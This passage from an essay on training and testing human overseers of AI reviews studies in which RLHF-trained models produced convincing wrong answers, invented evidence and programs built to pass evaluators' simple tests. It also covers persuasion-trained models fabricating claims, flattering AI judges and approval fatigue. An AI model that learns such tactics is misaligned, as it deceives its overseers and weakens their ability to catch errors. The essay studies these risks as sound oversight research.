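Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical benchmarks, but it depends heavily on the specialists being right. If 5% of the options they rule out are correct, the same AI system would appear to be right 61% of the time instead of 70%. The method also measures a system's average accuracy, which may not help an overseer judge a single diagnosis. If a specialist rules that diagnosis out, she learns that it is wrong, but if the specialist rules out a different disease, she still doesn't know whether to accept it. Many tasks, such as reviewing a program or a legal strategy, also don't come with a short list of options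 that specialists can divide among themselves.

### Selecting and training the judges

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that researchers should study the judges as carefully as the machines. They hoped that a programme like the forecasting tournaments could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Since AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, they proposed using people instead, with experts debating and a layperson judging. The researchers should know the answer, but the judge should not. Both debaters should also have to argue well, because an honest debater's win over an unskilled liar is weak evidence that the method works.

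Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists, including whether we can tell good judges from bad ones, whether the ability to judge debates carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. They stressed that this ability is different from knowledge, so it might carry over where expertise does not. Transfer matters most to them because nobody will have an independent answer to test the judges with on the hardest problems. They also announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

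Later experiments offer limited evidence on how to select judges. In Recchia's first study, people with stronger number skills did somewhat better at the main task (r = 0.25), and those who were better at syllogisms did slightly better (r = 0.15). Scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem, did not predict performance, and none of these traits was a significant predictor in fuller statistical models. Each person answered only four questions, so their scores were noisy, which may have hidden stronger relationships.

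The second study suggests that skill differs more than that. Of the ten people who researched 48 questions without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 points, about twice what luck alone would produce. Among the people who saw GPT-4's answers, it was 4 to 6 points, no more than luck would explain. Good and bad researchers apparently ended up with similar scores because both relied on the same answers. If so, an employer who picks the best judges may gain little unless those judges also do some of the work before they see the AI system's answers.

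Recchia and colleagues recorded how the two best performers worked and trained GPT-4o on 72 of their research sessions. The trained model did no better than GPT-4o did when simply asked the questions. They didn't teach the methods to other people, which would have tested Irving and Askell's idea more directly.

Of these questions, the effect of training has been studied least. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a related one. This measured what participants came to believe about the subject, not whether they became better judges. Like Bowman and Recchia, they did not compare trained and untrained groups, so we can't tell from these experiments how much training would help a person judge a stronger system.

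*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports a randomised test of training on a much simpler task at which machines outperform people. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, whose writers had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model that weighs individual words got 86% of the reviews right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers turned the patterns the model had found into short tutorials. Some gave written rules, such as that genuine reviews include more about the layout of the room. Others had people judge ten reviews and, after each one, showed them the right answer and highlighted the words that pointed to it.

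In the first experiment, 480 people either took one of five tutorials or had no training, then judged 20 new reviews. All five trained groups scored higher than the untrained one, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the trained groups still scored only about 60%. Which group a person was in explained about 3% of the variation in scores. Only two of the 480 people outscored the model on the 20 reviews they judged. Even so, 74% of those who took a tutorial called it useful. That figure rose to 90% in the group that received both rules and carefully chosen examples, although this group did no better than the other trained groups.

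People did better with help during the task. In a second experiment, another 480 people took the same tutorial, and those who also saw the telling words highlighted in each new review reached about 70% accuracy. Also showing them the model's verdict did not raise their accuracy significantly, even though following it every time would have given them about 86%. In a third experiment, everyone had highlights, and those who also took a tutorial were more accurate than those who did not. So training can help weaker judges and adds to the benefit of live assistance, but in these experiments it closed only a small part of the gap.

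Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest one reason. Many memorised the highlighted words without understanding why they mattered, and one summarised the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". "Chicago" is a good clue because all the hotels were there, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. In a review of a New York hotel, a mention of Chicago could be a specific comparison by someone who has stayed in both cities. A judge who has memorised the rule without understanding the reason for it will not notice that it no longer applies, and will go on marking honest reviews as fake.

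## Outputs shaped to win the judge's approval

Many of the signs people use to judge quality depend on how the work was produced, as "Chicago" did in the fake hotel reviews. Clear prose, an orderly structure and relevant references used to be decent signs of a good report, because usually only someone who knew the subject could produce them. An AI system can supply all three whether or not the content is right. A checker who learned her standard well from human work may therefore still misjudge AI work.

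### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's model of judgement helps explain this failure. People often can't observe the thing they are judging, such as tomorrow's weather or the severity of a disease. They see only cues imperfectly related to it, which act as a lens between the judge and the truth (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*). A judge's achievement in this model is the correlation between her judgements and the truth. In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The psychologists' median achievement was 0.47.

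To find out why a judge does well or badly, researchers fit two statistical models to the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts her judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is how well the cues predict quality when someone weights them in the best possible way.
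- Rs is the judge's consistency, or how closely her judgements follow her own usual weighting of the cues.
- G is the match between her weights and the true ones, measured as the correlation between the two models' predictions.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It can be above zero if she knows something relevant that isn't among the cues, such as that a figure in the report is wrong.

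Suppose a manager judges reports by their prose, structure and references. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and C is zero throughout.

| | G | Re | Rs | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports written by people | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Reports written by AI | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| AI reports, after training that perfects her weights | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
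| AI reports, with perfect consistency as well | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Training her to weight the cues perfectly raises her achievement by only 0.02. If she also became perfectly consistent, her achievement would still be only 0.30, because a judge who relies on these cues alone can't do better than Re. Exemplars, rubrics and rater training mostly aim to improve G and Rs, so they can't make up for cues that no longer predict quality.

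The starting values are realistic. Karelaia and Hogarth analysed 259 judgement tasks and found averages of 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.55 for achievement. A smaller synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, put achievement at 0.42 across 43 tasks. The fall in Re to 0.3 isn't based on such data, but shows what would follow if the cues weakened that much.

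The example also assumes that the best weights stay roughly the same when Re falls. But a cue can reverse, so that more polished reports tend to be worse. G may then turn negative, and if G were −0.9, the manager's achievement would be −0.22. Training would help her much more in this case, because correcting her weights would raise her achievement to 0.24.

### When good writing became cheap

Scientific papers may have gone through a reversal of this kind. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024 and used a detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. Among preprints posted from 2023 on, complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written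 without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused the reversal. The detector probably missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily, which would leave the less careful authors in the AI group. Reviewers may also have recognised AI prose and marked papers down for it. If they judged the science fairly, the result is partly reassuring because complex prose did not fool them, though it would be more likely to fool a reader who only skims the abstract. The data also end in June 2024, so the same relationship may not hold for papers written with current models.

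In April 2023, the hiring website Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the advertised job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied about 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. Beforehand, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 52%.

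People who had written poorly tailored letters gained most from the tool, so a good letter set an applicant apart less than before. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. An applicant who still read the advertisement carefully and wrote her own letter got less credit for it, because employers couldn't tell her letter from a generated one.

### Training on approval

Cover letters lost their value as a side effect of a writing tool, but training on human approval can weaken a judge's cues more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that are correct but also answers that sound confident, the system can raise its score by becoming more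 correct or more confident. On questions it can't answer, it can only become more confident. The cues the judge relies on then become less reliable.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with one built from general ratings of chatbots.

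| | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. People judging the trained models' story answers did about as well as chance in one version and worse than chance in the other. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was being lazy.

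Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often nonsensical or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote. This happened because the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

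In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems. The training software cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human readers or retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

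Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check it. This describes some oversight reasonably well, but not RLHF in general. The experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a model when its training rewards plausibility and it has little chance of being right, but not how often ordinary training has this effect. The models were also small and are now several generations old.

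Newer research gives better evidence of the pressure, though the evidence comes from systems that researchers trained to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

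In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) counted the claims a model invented when arguing historical criminal trials. The model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and its reward came almost entirely from convincing another AI system, which played a juror. When the juror started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six over 100 training steps. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but nothing in the reward favored them over invention.

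Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most by combining instructions about acceptable methods, a small number of honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. But they tested small models persuading an AI juror, and a human juror might have been harder or easier to fool.

Replacing human raters with AI systems may add further distortions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models also favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. A system trained to win such a judge's approval could therefore learn habits that a human overseer would not have rewarded.

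### Learning new cues

Judges can respond by changing which cues they use. Within a month of the tool's launch, employers on Freelancer.com were paying less attention to tailored letters, and experienced employers changed more than others. The correlation between being contacted and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs were completed, so the market seems to have adjusted. But they did not measure whether employers picked better workers, and relying on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

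An overseer can adapt only if she finds out which outputs were good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in one condition and for the wrong answer in another. Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

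People can learn within a few conversations that an assistant is unreliable, but the conversations alone are apparently not enough. This is easier in the experiment than it would be at work, because an assistant that is always wrong is much easier to identify than one that is wrong on one question in twenty.

Giving checkers the right answers may not be enough to train them when quality depends on many cues at once. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, people learned how much weight to give each cue better when they were told how the cues related to the truth. Learning the outcome of each judgement had no detectable benefit once the analysis accounted for other differences between the studies. Immediate feedback did help people spot AI-written text, but that task mostly required them to drop a few mistaken beliefs. For complex reports, a company would probably do better to have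 an expert analyse a sample of new outputs and tell the checkers what now distinguishes the good ones.

Even a correct new rule may not stay correct for long. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written security reports that they closed their reward scheme on 1 February 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, reports improved from March, even though almost all of them still showed signs of AI use. About 15–16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high as the rate in 2024. A maintainer who had learned in January to ignore reports that sounded like AI would, by April, have been dismissing nearly every report of a real vulnerability.

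Better models may not be the only reason for the change. Closing the reward scheme could also have put off people who were sending in junk for money. Either way, within about two months, sounding like AI no longer helped distinguish good reports from bad ones, because nearly every report did.

No study has measured how often overseers would need retraining. The cases of curl and Freelancer.com suggest that cues can change in weeks or months, so an annual course could easily be out of date. A company could instead test the cues whenever it adopts a new model or changes how it uses one. Suppose it establishes the true quality of 30 recent outputs and finds that the usual cues, weighted as before, correlate with quality at 0.3. The 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.60, which rules out the old figure of 0.8. Detecting a smaller decline would take many more outputs, and the method doesn't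 work if nobody can establish the outputs' true quality.

### Checking the content

A checker can also rely less on appearances and look for facts that settle whether the output is right. In the lens model, this can raise C. Suppose the manager who judges AI reports by their polish also checks some of the figures, and C rises from zero to 0.5. With Re at 0.3 and Rs at 0.8, the extra term is:

0.5 × √(1 − 0.3²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.29

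Her achievement rises from 0.22 to 0.50, a far larger gain than she would get from weighting the old cues perfectly. The choice of 0.5 is again only an illustration. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. That may mean experts use information the researchers didn't list, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Checking content works best when there is something independent to compare it with. In Wei and colleagues' trials, an invented claim could sway the juror, but anyone with the list of evidence could see that the claim wasn't on it. An AI checker could identify invented claims more easily when they came from later in training. Similarly, a reader can find out whether a cited paper supports a sentence by opening the paper, but can tell very little from how neat the citation looks.

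The order in which a judge works also matters. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested AI judges on wrong answers that a model had learned to make convincing. When told to recompute the answer, the judges still approved 71.9% of the wrong ones. When they had to commit to their own answer first, they approved 1.2%, even though the other answer was still in view. Adding more judges was less effective. A panel of three kinds of model accepted 55% of the errors even when all three had to approve. People also defer less to AI when they judge first.

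Training can also teach a model to pass a partial check. In Wen and colleagues' study, the students who judged the model's programs checked content by running tests, but they tended to write a few simple ones, and the model had learned to pass tests of that kind. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being fully correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. Where developers can't reward full correctness, overseers could at least vary their tests and keep some out of training.

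## Keeping the skill when AI does the work

Checking the content of AI output takes knowledge that people mostly pick up by doing the work themselves. An engineer who has written payroll software for ten years can probably find the fault in a payroll program that AI wrote. If she then spends five years approving programs without writing any, she may lose some of that ability. Colleagues who join during that time may never acquire it.

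### What operators lose by watching

The problem is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Both jobs need skills that the operator used to keep up by running the plant.

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level by hand with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only been watching an automated process may control it like a beginner. The operator will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Because operators take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

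Knowledge also fades. People quickly recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge expects people to understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practice. She also reports a worry that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

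Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of how fast skills fade. Some of it also applies better to a power station than to an office. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while someone reviewing a program can usually look up what she has forgotten, provided she notices that there is something to look up.

### Skill that never forms

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling, in which experienced doctors gradually lose an ability, from never-skilling, in which trainees don't develop it. A refresher might help experienced doctors, but trainees would need to learn the ability for the first time.

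*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

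The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). This means the average developer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group also didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

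Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
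| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These scores average about 51%, which implies an average of roughly two-thirds for the group without AI. Half the people in the table therefore did about as well as that group, or better. But the groups in the table are tiny. People also chose how they worked, so the more curious or capable developers may simply have asked more questions. To find out whether asking questions protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

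The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what developers would know after months on the job. Someone who lets the AI write everything today might learn the library next week, when the program breaks. But Shen and Tamkin suspect that AI agents, which carry out many steps without further instructions, would harm learning more than their chat assistant did, though they didn't test this.

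Learning with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned to examine the bowel with and without an AI tool. Those who had trained with the tool later did better on measures of quality, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The type of help may matter, because this tool marks a suspicious spot that the trainee must then examine, while a coding assistant can produce finished work that the user doesn't have to examine.

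### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval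 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues say Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. This means the doctors may not have been twice as busy, though they may have been seeing different patients.

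Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with the tool on was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had any AI. The difference was not significant after adjustment, but a useful tool should have raised the rate. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that the doctors had got worse and the tool made up only part of the loss. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those starting rates were partly luck.

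Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that doctors who expect the tool to spot growths may focus on other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

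A larger study in 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results. The table sets their results beside the Polish ones. (In Poland, the second and third columns cover the same months.)

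| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but had no clear gain or loss once it was gone. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears when the analysis allows for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian data make a loss of that size unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the tool. They may never have relied on it, which would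 make a loss of skill less likely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off once the tool is gone. If so, the decline reflected a habit more than a lost skill. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also studied doctors who kept switching between rooms with and without AI. Over three years and 4,712 examinations at one centre, detection without the tool did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss, but the result is still evidence against the idea that regular use of AI must wear skill away.

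I think the risk to experienced endoscopists is lower than the headlines about the Polish study suggested. But these studies provide little evidence about doctors who have used AI for ten years. The doctors in them also examined patients by hand throughout, while the AI analysed the same video they were watching. An engineer whose AI system writes the entire program gets much less practice than those doctors did.

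### What pilots keep

Pilots have supervised automation for far longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Werfelman (2015), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

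Casner and colleagues compared levels of automation, not the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so some pilots may have been weak at the mental tasks all along. But the results are consistent with Prophet's 1976 report that pilots generally kept well-learned motor skills, while skills such as carrying out procedures from memory declined after a few months without practice. The evidence on manual skills is mixed, however. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that heavy automation had weakened these skills.

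An overseer's skills are nearly all mental. Finding the fault in a program is more like tracking an aircraft's position without a map than like holding it level. If overseers' skills fade as the pilots' did, they may still be able to write a tidy function but have trouble following what a large system is doing.

### More output than anyone can read

A reviewer who keeps all her skill still has limited time. In an invented example, she needs 20 minutes to check a change to a program properly and has six hours a day for it, so she can check 18 changes. She finds 70% of the faults in the changes she checks properly. If AI agents produce 90 changes a day, her skill counts for little because she can properly check only a fifth of them.

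| What she does | Share of all faults she finds |
|---|---|
| Checks 18 changes picked at random | 14% |
| The same, after training raises her hit rate to 80% | 16% |
| Checks 18 changes that contain half the faults, without the training | 35% |
| Checks 18 at random after the output doubles, without the training | 7% |

She gains far more from choosing the right changes than from checking each one better. Knowing where faults are likely is a skill too, and she probably learned it by writing such programs. Skimming can also make sense. At four minutes for each of the 90 changes, she would do better than in the first row if she caught more than one fault in seven.

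*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this problem worse. To supervise an agent properly, a person has to follow its plans, tool use and written reasoning, which arrive faster than she can read. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and people who have approved many requests tend to stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

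They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new measurements, and the slogan covers two problems, fatigue and loss of skill. A reviewer who is too tired to read the fiftieth request may be sharp again the next morning, and shorter shifts would help her. But if she has forgotten how databases work, rest won't bring that knowledge back. Evidence of fatigue doesn't show that skill is being lost, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that the loss is far from automatic.

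Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful checking even harder. Training on human approval can weaken the cues people use to judge output, and in this loop people also get worse at judging. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper doesn't show that it has.

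It is hard to judge how far staff at AI companies have stopped reading code. The share of new code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of it people read, and Daniel Selsam's remark about barely looking at raw code describes one researcher's habits. Reading less code could be harmless if staff focus on the parts where a mistake would matter most, but they could also be approving more code without reading it.

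### Scheduled work without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors work with the AI switched off during some routine work or in simulations. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends periodic practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their underlying task unaided, and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions.

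These are recommendations rather than research findings, and none comes with a tested number of hours. The colonoscopy studies are the closest thing to a test, although they weren't designed as one. After the tool arrived in Poland, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If they really lost skill, working unaided almost half the time wasn't enough to prevent it. The doctors in Okumura's study had AI in half the rooms, and their skill did not decline. We can't derive a minimum amount of unaided work from these studies, because similar amounts went with an apparent loss in one and no loss in the other.

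The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma while working unaided usually doesn't find out, so she gets none of the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skill depends on. Practising on recorded cases with known answers would give her that feedback without denying any patient a helpful tool. A programmer gets good feedback from fixing a real bug by hand, because the program either works afterwards or doesn't. But Bainbridge points out that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies, not set responses to particular faults.

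Employers may also find it hard to make people work without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These paid online participants had little reason to care about learning the library, but an employee with a deadline also has a reason to cheat.

### Attempting the task first

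People could also get practice during ordinary work by trying a task before asking the AI for help. There is decent evidence that judging a case first makes people less likely to follow a wrong answer from the AI, but this immediate benefit is only weak evidence about whether they keep the skill.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves. They scored 65%, against 39% for those who had the AI write everything, and took only two and a half minutes longer. The results hint that developers can score much higher for little extra time, if asking only about concepts caused the difference. The same approach would add far more time on a task that takes a person three days and an AI system ten minutes.

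A partial attempt might take less time. A programmer could write down what she thinks is causing a bug before asking the AI to fix it, then see whether she was right. This would exercise the skill on which the AI users fell furthest behind. The developers who kept handing their errors to the AI were the slowest and lowest-scoring group, though again there were only four of them. We can't tell from an experiment that lasted about an hour whether one such attempt a day would keep a skilled person skilled, or whether she would need ten.

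### Testing people without AI

Regular tests would show whether the practice is working. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track doctors' performance with and without AI, because a good combined result can hide a decline in their unaided performance.

Ordinary work is a slow way to measure whether one person's unaided skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided examinations from before the fall and 820 from after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could therefore tell whether its doctors had got worse as a group, but could rarely tell which of them had.

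A test with known answers is more efficient because the tester chooses how many faults to include. To detect a fall in someone's hit rate from 80% to 60%, she would need about 80 faulty items in each test, plus sound ones to measure false alarms. Each test would take one person most of a day. If the question is only whether the team has declined, twenty people could judge four faulty items each instead. Planting errors in ordinary work, as airports do, would spread the test over months, but it would measure how well people check with the AI's answer in front of them, not what they could do without it.

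How often to test depends on how fast the skill fades, and the figures we have come from other jobs. Prophet's pilots lost mental skills within months. The Polish doctors' detection fell within three months, though that may not have been a loss of skill. If either figure applies to checking AI output, a yearly test would often find the problem late. Testing every few months would be a reasonable start, and a company could test less often if scores held steady.

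People who have always worked with AI need to be compared with a fixed standard rather than their own earlier scores, because they may have been weak from the start. That standard could come from giving the same test to people who learned the job without AI. A company that wants to do this should test them soon, while it still employs enough of them.

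## Rules and audits that require competent overseers

Employers can largely decide how to train and test overseers, but lawmakers have begun to set minimum requirements. The EU AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them at work. A hospital that buys an AI system to read mammograms is a deployer.

### What European law requires

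Article 4, on AI literacy, covers the most people. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms.

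A company can probably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some of its staff learn little from it. Before the change, the European Commission had advised that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The change may matter less than it seems, since a company can't guarantee a level of competence it can't measure, and 20 hours of AI-literacy training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from a chatbot's errors.

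The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Deployers have a separate duty under Article 26 to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as worded in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

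| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff | Already applies |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | December 2027 or August 2028 |

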